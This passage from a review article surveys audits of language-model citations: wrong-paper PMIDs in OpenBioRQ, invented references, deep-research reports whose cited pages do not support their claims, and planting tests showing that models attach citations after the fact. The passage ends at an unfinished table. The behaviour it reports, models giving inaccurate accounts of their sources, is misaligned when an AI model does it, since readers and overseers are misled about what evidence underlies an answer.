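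Both models caught five of the person's six, so they differed mainly over citations that the person accepted. The person and GLM-5.1 gave the same verdict on 36 of the 50 citations, or 72%. That sounds reasonable, but most of the citations were not marked wrong by either, and two raters who marked the same numbers at random would agree 61% of the time. Kappa measures the improvement over that baseline:

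kappa = (0.72 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) ≈ 0.29

For Opus 4.7, the raw agreement was 86% and kappa was 0.51.

If the person was right in every case, the same proportions would lower both judges' overall rates to about 7%. That figure is probably too low, because Jeong deliberately filled the sample with disputed cases. This also makes the kappas lower than they would be on a random sample. The person could also have mistaken a shared topic for support, in which case the true rate would be higher.

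People and model judges can agree much better when the evidence is short. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators and a model judge labelled 70 pairs of clinical claims and quotations as full, partial or no support. Kappa was between 0.81 and 0.86 for any two raters. They could read the relevant words directly in the quotation, whereas OpenBioRQ's raters had to decide what an abstract implied about a specialised claim.

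Medical experts have not yet checked the OpenBioRQ citations, and their review may not settle every case. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of model judges, found a median agreement of 83% with experts across 13 studies. In one of those studies, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. A single expert's labels would therefore be a weak standard for borderline citations.

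### Citations from memory

The highest error rate in OpenBioRQ came from its reference answers, which a language model wrote as background for the checklists. Nearly all of their PMIDs existed, but about 74% of roughly 360 citations did not support the claims they were cited for. Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.1 judged the same 147 citations and found 72.8% and 73.5% unsupported, respectively.

Jeong did not use these citations as correct answers, and warns others against doing so. Many benchmarks use reference answers written by models. If a grader treats the sources cited in those answers as correct, a system could lose credit for citing a better paper.

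*Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers* (Saqlain, 2026) suggests that wrong papers can appear when models cite from memory. Two small Google models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, had to decide whether the scientific literature supported, contradicted, or had too little information to judge each of 100 biomedical claims. In one condition, they had no search tool and could cite any PMIDs they knew. They gave 335 PMIDs, of which 327 existed, but a model judge found only 3 of those 327 relevant to the claim. For a claim about molecules that regulate the immune system, one model cited a paper called "The proper eyeglasses for children".

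When the same models could write their own PubMed queries, 67% of their citations were relevant. The judge seems reliable enough for this comparison, since it accepted 21 of 25 correct papers and rejected all 25 mismatched ones in a control test. Relevance is also an easier standard to meet than support.

Adding a search tool changed the models' verdicts far less than their citations. The two models were right on 55% and 59% of the claims without the tool, and each was right on 62% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. A model can evidently contain a good deal of information about a subject and still almost never give the correct PMID for a paper about it. Saqlain tested only small models on short claims, so larger models may get more PMIDs right.

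Memory may account for some of the wrong papers in OpenBioRQ too, because its agents often skipped the search. On a set of 1,969 questions, GLM-5.1 answered 20.8% without using a tool, Qwen3.6 19.6% and DeepSeek-V4 31.3%. On a harder set of 525, the shares for GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4 rose above 60%. Jeong does not report error rates separately for answers with and without a search, so the size of this effect is unknown. Memory can't be the whole explanation if those agents behaved like Saqlain's searching models, because a third of those models' citations were irrelevant even though nearly all of them came from the search results.

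### The test on 879 answers

Jeong then asked whether answers with wrong-paper citations were worse grounded. The test used 879 answers that had both audited citations and a verdict on the checklist's grounding item, which excluded the many answers that cited nothing. Across the 1,969 questions, DeepSeek-V4 included citations in 38.5% of its answers, Qwen3.6 in 23.9% and GLM-5.1 in 3.9%.

The risk ratio was 1.07 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.31). A risk ratio is the share of one group with an outcome divided by the share of another group with it, so 1 means no difference. Under a stricter definition, which required at least one citation that supported its claim, the ratio was 1.06 (interval 0.99 to 1.13). Both intervals include 1, so the test detected no link.

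Jeong does not state which group is the numerator of the ratio, but that ratio and the odds ratio of 1.33 for the strict result together imply shares of about 82% and 77%. The most natural reading is that 82% of the answers with a wrong-paper citation met the strict definition, against 77% of the answers without one. If the ratio instead compared the shares of answers that failed the definition, only about 18% of the answers with a wrong-paper citation would have met it. That seems too low, since 37% of all citations gave full support and answers usually had several citations.

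On this reading, answers with a wrong paper were slightly more likely to count as grounded, though the difference may be due to chance. The direction matters because a reader would expect the opposite.

A null result does not prove that grounding and citation errors are independent. Under the first interval, answers with a wrong paper could be anywhere from 12% less likely to 31% more likely to pass the grounding item. But even at the lower end, poor grounding would be a weak warning sign of a wrong paper. If a third of all answers contained a wrong paper and those answers were 12% less likely to pass, 31% of the passing answers would still contain one, so selecting well-grounded answers would barely reduce the risk.

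Of the passing answers that cited a wrong paper, 73% also had a citation that supported its claim. These answers fit Jeong's account well because each has real evidence and a separate faulty reference.

The other 27% passed the grounding item without any citation that the audit found fully supportive. Some may have had citations with partial support, which was common. Others may have passed because of a tool result or a study named in the text, which the checklist accepts but the audit of identifiers would miss. In the remaining cases, the checklist judge was probably wrong to accept the evidence. Jeong does not report how many answers fall into each group, so it is safer to say that about three-quarters of these answers, rather than all of them, were grounded despite citing a wrong paper.

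### What could hide a link

The checklist judge did not open the cited papers, so it had little chance of detecting a PMID that belonged to the wrong study. Its scores would therefore tend to show no relationship with such errors. In the Alzheimer's disease example, an answer could satisfy the grounding item by naming the study by Xie and colleagues, whatever PMID followed.

Another result from OpenBioRQ adds to this doubt. On the hardest questions, GLM-5.1 scored 17.1% on the grounding items with its search tools and 19.3% without them. This is partly because GLM-5.1 often didn't use the tools when it had them. Still, a measure of real evidence should normally favour a model that can look evidence up, so the grounding items may partly reward naming well-known studies from memory.

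The strict definition partly answers this objection because it relies on the audit, in which a judge did read the abstracts. The test using this definition still found no link. But like the original test, it compares whole answers instead of individual claims. An answer might cite a good paper for the effect of sleep on brain clearance and a wrong one for a drug trial. The good paper makes the answer count as grounded, and the wrong one has no bearing on the claim that the good paper supports. Testing whether wrong papers are cited more often for poorly grounded claims would require matching each grounding item to the citations for the same claim.

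Differences in the number of citations can also hide or even reverse a real negative link between citing good papers and citing wrong ones. An answer with ten citations has more chances to include both kinds than an answer with two.

In an invented example, half of all answers have two citations and half have ten. Each citation independently has a 37.4% chance of full support, a 46.7% chance of partial support and a 15.9% chance of being a wrong paper, which are the rates from the audit. An answer counts as grounded if at least one citation gives full support.

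| Answers | Grounded, among those with a wrong paper | Grounded, among those without one |
|---|---|---|
| Two citations | 41% | 69% |
| Ten citations | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Both kinds together | 84% | 75% |

A wrong paper makes good grounding much less likely in answers with two citations, since it is one of only two, but makes hardly any difference in answers with ten. Yet when the two groups are combined, answers with a wrong paper look better grounded, because most of them have ten citations. The combined risk ratio is 1.11, close to the 1.06 in Jeong's strict test. This does not show that the same thing happened in OpenBioRQ, but comparing answers with equal numbers of citations could rule it out.

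Length can affect checklist scores in other ways too. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compared two systems that answered questions from a small collection of research papers. One averaged 740 words per answer and the other 385, and the longer answers contained about twice as many claims. The study did not control for length, and according to the paper, the extra length plausibly raised scores on two of the criteria by leaving more room for structure and for links between papers.

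A second study avoids some of these problems by measuring the share of statements that are supported, rather than whether an answer contains one bad citation. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) examined AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries above Google's search results. They submitted 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written scoring criteria for each question. One model checked whether the cited pages supported each statement, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers against the physicians' criteria.

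The correlation between the share of supported statements and the score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Overviews without citations scored 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for those with citations. Among 1,714 short questions, which are closer to ordinary searches, the correlation was weakly positive at 0.06.

This outcome differs from Jeong's because an answer can satisfy a physician without resting on any evidence the reader can see. Grading errors also push a correlation toward zero, and the model's judgments of support matched those of human coders on only 81% of 100 sampled statements. A strong link would probably have shown up among so many answers, but a modest one could have been missed. Agnoli and colleagues' result therefore strengthens the point that a good answer is weak evidence of good citations, but it leaves open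 whether the two are unrelated.

### The chance of at least one wrong paper

A low error rate per citation can still affect most answers if each answer has many citations. If every citation has the same chance p of being a wrong paper, and errors are independent, an answer with n citations has at least one wrong paper with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At an error rate of 15.9%, the chance that neither of two citations has this error is 0.841 × 0.841, or about 71%, so the chance of at least one wrong paper is about 29%. The table gives the results for several rates from the audit.

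| Rate per citation | 2 citations | 5 citations | 10 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6% (DeepSeek-V4, Opus 4.7 judging) | 15% | 33% | 55% |
| 10.6% (all three models, Opus 4.7 judging) | 20% | 43% | 67% |
| 15.9% (all three models, GLM-5.1 judging) | 29% | 58% | 82% |
| 20.2% (Qwen3.6, GLM-5.1 judging) | 36% | 68% | 90% |

Even at the lowest of these rates, an answer with ten citations is more likely than not to contain a wrong paper. The choice of judge matters less for a long reference list than for a single citation, because a long list usually contains an error at either judge's rate.

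However, treating errors as independent is a simplification. A model may get most of its PMIDs wrong when it answers from memory but nearly all of them right after a good search. Errors would then cluster in some answers, and fewer answers would contain one than the table suggests.

Fake references can be concentrated in some answers rather than spread evenly, as data from mathematics show. In *ResearchMath-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 720 attempts by eight open-weight models at research-level problems and judged 17.6% of the references to be fake. The average attempt had about 28 references, so if the errors were independent, more than 99% of attempts would contain at least one fake, but only 54.0% did. (Jeong quotes the 54% as though it were the share of references.)

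Some of the gap arises because the models ranged from about 2 to 60 references per attempt. But a calculation using each model's average number of references and error rate still predicts fake references in about 79% of attempts. Fake references probably cluster, although variation in the number of references within each model could explain part of the remaining gap.

If wrong papers cluster in the same way, more answers will contain none, but the affected answers will have several each. A reader who finds one wrong paper would then have good reason to check the rest of the list.

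## How often citations fail in other audits

The OpenBioRQ audit covered three open-weight models and one field. Audits of other models, in medicine, mathematics and general research, have also found many citations to real sources that do not support the claims they are cited for. None of these audits tested a model released after mid-2026, so current systems may have different failure rates.

Reported failure rates range from about 3% to more than 90%, largely because researchers count different things. Some check only whether a reference exists. Others check whether any source listed in the answer supports a statement, or whether the specific page cited for that statement supports it. Some calculate the share of individual statements or citations that fail, and others calculate the share of answers with at least one failure.

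### Medical answers

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Their program, SourceCheckup, splits each answer into statements and uses a language model to check them against the answer's sources. It compared about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of answers, and some sources contradicted the answer. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement.

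Those two results for GPT-4o suggest that the errors cluster in some answers. If 30% of statements failed independently, 66% of three-statement answers would contain a failure, and the share would be higher for longer answers.

Four of the SourceCheckup researchers explain its scoring rule in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an article about an earlier round of tests. A statement counts as supported if at least one source in the same answer supports it. SourceCheckup therefore misses a wrong-paper citation whenever another source in the answer supports the claim. But it also counts unsupported statements that have no citation, whereas Jeong audited only citations. For both reasons, the 30% for GPT-4o can't be compared directly with the 15.9% in OpenBioRQ.

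Some of the failures would be hard for a patient to notice. GPT-4 with web search recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the heart in one direction. The cited source covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send it in both directions and use less energy. In another answer, the model wrote that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups of people, and cited a study with the opposite conclusion.

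The earlier round covered five models and 1,200 questions. Four of the models gave a significant share of web addresses that did not work. GPT-4 with web search did not have this problem, but up to 30% of its statements were still not supported by its sources.

The results also varied by type of question. The questions came from Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate articles for doctors, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. GPT-4 with web search did worst on the Reddit questions, with 30% of its answers fully supported. Such questions often span several areas of medicine and may have no clear answer, so a test with mainly textbook questions would show a higher share of fully supported answers.

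Doctors reviewed hundreds of the pairs to check the automatic grader. Its grades matched their consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. This is good evidence that the grader works, though a consensus is easier to match than an individual doctor because it is less affected by any one doctor's mistakes.

### Literature reviews by OpenScholar

*Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models* (Asai, 2024) introduced OpenScholar, a tool for scientists built to avoid such failures. OpenScholar searches 45 million open-access papers, retrieves relevant passages and writes a review that cites them. The paper appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, as the tool's developer, Ai2, announced in *Now in Nature* (2026).

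According to UW-Madison Data Science's *OpenScholar*, a summary of the research, the OpenScholar system's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts, while GPT-4o invented citations 78% to 90% of the time. These findings measure different things, since the GPT-4o figure counts only references that don't exist. A system that retrieves real papers will rarely invent references, so matching experts on citation accuracy is the more demanding result.

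Sixteen experts with PhD-level training also compared OpenScholar's reviews with reviews written by people. They preferred the reviews from one version of the system 70% of the time, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*. We can learn little about the citations from that preference, because the researchers attributed the advantage mainly to breadth and depth of information. Reviews from the system's two versions averaged 1,447 and 706 words, against 424 for the human ones.

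### References that do not exist

Models that answer without searching make a more basic mistake, which is to invent references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026), one of the largest tests, asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Naser looked up 69,557 references in three scholarly databases and classified a reference as invented if no record matched its title, authors and year closely enough. The share of invented references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 Mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

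These rates are probably somewhat too high. When another model searched the web for 75 of the references classified as invented, it found that 8 were real. For the main rates, Naser also counted only close matches as real, but 71 of 75 looser matches were real too.

All ten models invented more references when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" work (74.1%) than for "seminal and foundational" work (55.0%). Both rates are well above the average of about 42% for all the references, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. The difference is probably because famous old papers appear many times in the training data, while recent ones may not appear at all. Consistent with this, 95.6% of the references that at least three models gave were real.

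The same explanation fits differences between subjects. Naser cites a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. In computer science, *GhostCite* (2026) found that 80% of the references 13 models gave on digital libraries were invalid, compared with 48% on programming languages. A model's measured fabrication rate therefore depends heavily on the topics tested.

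Training a model on scientific papers doesn't necessarily improve its references. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to write a paragraph on each of 2,500 scientific concepts and then supply references for it. In every pair compared, the model with extra scientific training scored lower on references than the general model it was built from. The models with extra training included OpenScholar's 8-billion-parameter model.

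Their score, CiteVal, combines the share of references that are real with the number of real references. If a model gives n references and v of them exist, then:

precision = v / n

recall = v / 5, up to a maximum of 1

CiteVal = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The 5 is the median number of references across all models and prompts. A model that gives two references, both real, scores 0.57, while a model that gives ten, half of them invented, scores 0.67. A low score can therefore result from giving few references rather than from inventing them. Perplexity's Sonar, which searches the web, had the best score, 0.45, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.26. The test checked references only against the CrossRef index, so a real source missing from it would count as invented.

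The result for OpenScholar is consistent with its good performance on literature reviews. OpenScholar normally writes from passages it has already found, but Abu Ahmad and colleagues requested references after the paragraph was finished and checked only whether the references existed.

Fabrication may also depend on how hard the task is. The ResearchMath problems were extremely hard, and 54% of the attempts at them contained a fake reference. Son and colleagues had two strong models grade 1,000 attempts from their training data, which two open-weight models had generated, and the graders accepted only about 4% as correct. A model that can't solve a problem may be more likely to invent a theorem that would solve it, so the fabrication rate could be lower on easier mathematics.

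Stronger models make such errors too. *QED* (2026), a paper on a system that writes mathematical proofs, reports that "a high percentage" of the citations in research-level proofs by models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had errors when no separate program checked them. Some cited theorems did not exist, and some real sources did not contain the stated result. Such an error can invalidate a proof, because every later step may depend on the missing result.

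Web search reduces fabrication but doesn't eliminate it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* found that models with access to search results still invented 3% to 13% of the URLs they cited. The same paper points to CiteME, an earlier benchmark in which a model reads an excerpt from a paper and has to name the work the excerpt cites. Leading models at the time got 4% to 18% right and an agent with search tools got 35%, compared with 70% for human experts. These results suggest that finding the right paper for a claim is difficult even when the claim is correct.

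### Research reports with web search

Deep research systems usually cite pages that exist, but their main weakness is that those pages don't always support the claims they're cited for. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on questions from two benchmarks, DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Links that opened | Pages on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
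| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open-weight) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.4 shows the pattern most clearly. Only one of its links failed to open in 2,159 checks, and nearly all the pages were on topic, but fewer than half of its citations passed the fact check. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2. Naser also found that Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5 on invented references.

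Several features of the method probably lower the support scores. For example, it applies each citation to all the uncited sentences before it. If a citation is meant only for the last sentence of a three-sentence passage, and the source supports only that sentence, the grader records one success and two failures even though the citation is correct.

The fact check also gives a citation no credit if the facts are "contradicted, absent, or uncertain". The combined rate therefore does not distinguish a source that refutes a claim from one the judge could not interpret, although these are very different problems for a reader.

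Long pages may cause further errors. For the relevance test, Onweller and colleagues shortened the page text to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. They don't mention doing this for the fact check. If they did shorten it there, any evidence past the cutoff would have counted as absent.

The researchers adjusted their model judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments, but they don't report how often it agreed with them. With a sample of that size, a measured agreement of 85% would be uncertain by seven to ten percentage points. Models with similar scores could easily rank differently under another judge.

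The number of questions is also unclear. The paper gives a total of 130, but some models produced cited reports for 83.3% or 96.7% of the questions, and neither percentage is possible with 130. All the reported success rates are possible with 30. OSS-120B and the other two open-weight models produced cited reports for only 17% to 40% of the questions, so each model's citation scores may come from about a dozen reports or fewer.

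None of these problems would easily explain the whole gap between relevance and support. The scores probably overstate how often a model misuses a source, but the error would have to be very large for the true figure to be close to 94% rather than 48%.

### More searching and less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make before writing. The table shows the share of citations that passed the fact check.

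| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The score fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. (The average drop, which the paper reports as 42%, is also in percentage points.) At every depth, at least 92% of links opened and at least 92% of pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model with more pages in its context is more likely to mix up which page contained which fact.

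The starting rates are uncertain because a report based on two tool calls probably has few citations, though the paper does not give the number at each depth. GPT-5.4's 78.6% could be as few as 11 citations out of 14, and Claude's 80.0% could be 4 out of 5. With 14 citations, the true rate could plausibly be from about 52% to 92%. GPT-5.4's decline is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, but Claude's smaller decline is less certain.

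Overload is only one possible explanation. A model that has searched more may write more specific claims, which are harder to support than general ones. It may also write longer passages between citations, so the parser would assign more uncited sentences to each one. To separate these effects, researchers would need to have the models write the same claims from different numbers of pages.

The much larger *Verified Misguidance* study, which covered 112,000 answers from ten models with web search, also complicates the idea that more sources mean worse citations. The share of citations that misrepresented their source fell from 33.7% in answers with one to five citations to 28.2% in answers with more than twenty. The number of pages cited is a different measure from the number of searches made, but if too many sources generally overloaded models, this share would probably have risen.

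### Citations that miss the right source

In *DeepTRACE* (ICLR 2026), Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues looked for support across an answer's whole source list. They put 303 questions to public search and research systems in August 2025. Of these, 168 were about debates, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine.

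Their method records which sources each statement cites and which sources actually support it. Three measures follow:

citation accuracy = citations that support their statement / all citations

citation thoroughness = citations that support their statement / all statement-source pairs with support

unsupported statements = relevant statements that no listed source supports / all relevant statements

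In the paper's illustration, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so its citation accuracy is 57%. Yet only one of its six relevant statements has no support from any listed source. For this answer, an audit like SourceCheckup would show mostly supported statements, while an audit of citations would show frequent errors. The answer's thoroughness is 40%, because it cites only four of the ten pairs in which a source supports a statement.

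| System | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| You.com Deep Research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% |

The paper's headline range for citation accuracy is 40% to 80%, but GPT-5 with ordinary web search scored below it. GPT-5 in deep research mode was the most accurate system tested. The two modes search and write differently, so a model's name alone is a poor guide to its citation accuracy.

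Citation accuracy doesn't measure how much of an answer is supported. More than half of the citations from Perplexity's deep research mode supported their statements, but it averaged only one citation for every five statements. By the audit's count, the listed sources supported almost none of its relevant statements.

These figures warrant some caution, partly because the model judge's decisions about support correlated only moderately (0.62) with human labels on 100 cases. GPT-5 was both the default judge and one of the tested models, although its low score with web search makes a consistent bias in its own favour unlikely. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another. For GPT-5 Deep Research and another system, the shares of relevant statements and of unsupported statements add up to exactly 100% despite having different denominators, which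 could be a coincidence or a calculation error.

### Sources of the wrong type

A citation can also fail because its source is poorly suited to the question. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), an article on health misinformation, distinguishes between a source that supports a claim and one that is adequate for the reader's situation and intended action. A supplement seller's blog might support a claim about a vitamin word for word and still be a bad basis for choosing a dose.

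*Verified Misguidance* measured how often AI-generated answers cite unsuitable sources, using 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities in fields such as medicine, law, programming and personal finance. The researchers collected the answers over 15 days in March and April 2026 and could evaluate 761,495 citations. A table prepared in advance rated each type of source from 1 to 5 for each subject. A wiki or forum page, for example, gets 5 for programming and 1 for medicine. Citations rated 1 or 2 counted as unsuitable.

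By this standard, 27.1% of citations went to an unsuitable type of source. The share was 38.3% in subjects such as health and finance, where bad advice can be especially harmful, and 21.1% elsewhere. The table is based only on source type, so for a medical question, a specialist's careful blog post fails and an outdated official page passes.

A separate score, also from 1 to 5, measured whether the answer represented its source faithfully. On this score, 30.6% of citations received a 1 or 2, which counted as failing. Most of these were complete failures, in which the claim was absent from the source rather than distorted.

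Models that were better at choosing suitable sources were often worse at representing sources accurately, and vice versa. GPT-5 used unsuitable sources for 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented 42.3% of its sources. Claude Haiku used unsuitable sources for 30.1% of its citations but misrepresented 12.3% of its sources. Choosing a model by either score alone could therefore make the other problem worse.

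GPT-5's results also show why failure rates from different audits don't belong in one ranking. *DeepTRACE* implies that 68.6% of GPT-5's citations failed with web search, against 42.3% in *Verified Misguidance*. *DeepTRACE* used yes-or-no judgments, whereas *Verified Misguidance* passes citations with a middling score of 3. The audits also used different questions, judges and ways of accessing the model, so neither figure is GPT-5's true error rate.

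As with the fake references in mathematics, these errors seem to cluster in certain answers. Claude Sonnet misrepresented its source in 13.1% of citations and averaged 12.7 citations per answer. If the errors were independent, about 83% of its answers would contain at least one, but only 62.9% did. When unsuitable sources and pages with the wrong purpose are also counted, 71% to 96% of answers had at least one failure, depending on the model.

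The researchers could retrieve the pages for only 63.2% of the citations. Forums and blogs often blocked their program, so the true share of unsuitable sources is probably higher than 27.1%. The effect of the missing pages on the rate of misrepresentation is harder to guess. The model judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed well with people on a sample, but *Verified Misguidance* treats the comparisons between models as more reliable than the absolute rates.

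Differences between companies explained 88% of the variation in misrepresentation and 96% of the variation in source suitability. A company's models generally share a search system, which may be why its larger models rarely chose much better sources. Reasoning before answering helped in one case. Perplexity's reasoning model misrepresented 18.0% of its sources, compared with 34.1% for its standard model, but the two used unsuitable sources about equally often.

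All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it correctly every time. The models from Perplexity and Google cited marketing blogs and misrepresented them in 80% to 100% of their citations.

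## Whether the model used the source it cites

Auditors can find citations to the wrong paper by comparing each claim with the text of its source, but this comparison can't show where the claim came from. A faithful citation must also name a source that influenced the claim. Researchers have looked for that influence by changing the documents a model is given or the activity inside the model as it writes.

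### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues reasoned that if a citation marks the origin of a claim, adding irrelevant text to another document should not move it. Their test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question from several retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words of one claim into a passage that the model did not cite for that claim.
3. The model answers the same question again with the altered passage among its documents.
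4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for the claim.

The passage that the model first cited stays available throughout, so a model that cites what it used has no obvious reason to switch.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. One question was who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him stating that he played the part. Another passage summarised an episode of a Batman cartoon and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of this summary, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead.

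Wallat and colleagues ran the original test on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, using real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. They inserted words into three kinds of passage.

| Where the researchers planted the words | Cases in which Command R+ cited that passage for the claim |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A relevant passage that the first answer did not cite | 57% |
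| A passage that the first answer cited for something else | 55% |

These percentages cover only the cases in which the old statement reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time.

Wallat and colleagues go too far in concluding that post-rationalisation is common and affects up to 57% of citations. Their test measures how often a planted phrase attracts a citation, and ordinary documents contain no planted phrases. A citation that moves shows that its placement depended partly on matching words, but the answer need not have come from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could have taken Ledger's name from the passage about him and then matched a reference by its wording.

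A citation that stays in place doesn't prove that the model used the source either, since a model can answer from memory and then cite the best-fitting passage. Wallat and colleagues also acknowledge that their test assumes the added text does not change where the model gets its answer.

### A control with nothing planted

Editing the documents might change a model's citations whatever words the researchers plant. Khan and Bhuyan therefore ran each case again without the planted words and subtracted the result:

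attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | nothing planted)

For relevant but uncited passages, the second term is zero by design. Khan and Bhuyan selected each passage because the original answer did not cite it for the claim. Removing the added words restores the original documents, and the models always chose the most likely next word, so the same input produced the same answer. Of 10,720 records checked, only six were exceptions in which the answer already cited the passage for the claim, and all six came from answers that repeated a sentence.

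The researchers had replaced one of the original passages with a random passage from a different question. A model might cite the replacement even with nothing planted, so the random passages needed a control. Models cited the replacement under those conditions in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

The control made the biggest difference for passages that the first answer cited for another claim. When the researchers counted a citation to the altered passage anywhere in the new answer, Qwen2.5-7B appeared to follow the planted words in 79% to 90% of cases. This rate was high because the researchers had chosen only passages that the first answer already cited. The control rate was therefore 100%, and subtracting it left an attributable rate of −10 to −21 percentage points.

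Counting only citations attached to the claim in question gave attributable rates of 11% to 20% for these passages. Wallat and colleagues say they also looked at citations for the selected statement, so this artefact probably does not explain their 55%.

Khan and Bhuyan's main measure is the rate for relevant but uncited passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, this rate ranged from 2.9% to 14.8% across four sets of questions. The lowest rate was for a set based on web pages, and the others were for sets based on Wikipedia. The web set also had longer answers, and the study cannot separate the effect of answer length from that of the document source. A rate from one collection of documents is therefore a poor guide to the same model's behaviour on another, such as scientific papers.

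### Why 57% and 14% are not comparable

On Natural Questions, the dataset both studies used, Command R+ cited the altered passage in 57% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 14.0%. The new control does not explain the difference, because it subtracts nothing from the rate for relevant but uncited passages.

The studies also differed in how many citations they allowed and how much text they planted. Command R+ could attach more than one reference to a statement, so it could add the altered passage and keep the original. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so their model had to replace its first source to cite the altered passage. Wallat and colleagues planted the whole cited statement, usually a short phrase such as "Emperor penguin", while Khan and Bhuyan planted four words of a longer sentence.

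The studies also counted different cases. Wallat and colleagues left out cases in which the planted words did not reappear, while Khan and Bhuyan scored every case. Khan and Bhuyan objected to the earlier filter because the same words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even with nothing planted. If Wallat and colleagues had counted every case they left out as a citation that did not move, their figure would have been between 36% and 40% instead of 57%, which is still far above 14.0%.

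The results for random passages are much closer. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 116 of the 936 cases in which the statement reappeared, or 8.6% of all 1,344 cases. Qwen2.5-7B had an attributable rate of 10.8% on the same dataset. The studies therefore differ mainly on relevant passages. One possible reason, which neither study tested, is that Command R+ predicts which passages are relevant before it writes, which could exclude a random passage but let in a relevant one as an extra reference.

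### Whether planted words can justify a citation

Citing a passage may be reasonable once it contains the claim's words. Khan and Bhuyan raise this objection themselves, since they told the model to answer only from the passages provided.

Whether the altered passage supports the claim depends on what the planted words add. "Heath Ledger plays the" names neither a role nor a film, so it would be hard to argue that the cartoon summary now supports the claim. But if the planted words were "was completed in 1889" and the passage was about the Eiffel Tower, the altered passage would support a claim about the tower's completion date, and the new citation would be correct. The model might also have used the altered passage the second time.

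Relevant passages are more likely than random ones to supply the missing subject in this way, which may partly explain why they attracted more citations. Khan and Bhuyan did not check the moved citations by hand, so we don't know what share a careful reader would accept. They also always added the words at the end of a passage, which could have inflated the rates if the model favours text in that position.

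### Training that rewards correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also asked whether training a model to find correct answers improves its citations. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, whose developers had trained them from that model by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. The developers based the reward on how well the final answer matched a reference answer, and R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its search. Citing the wrong passage did not reduce the reward for a correct answer.

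The table shows how often each model's citation followed words planted in a relevant but uncited passage.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
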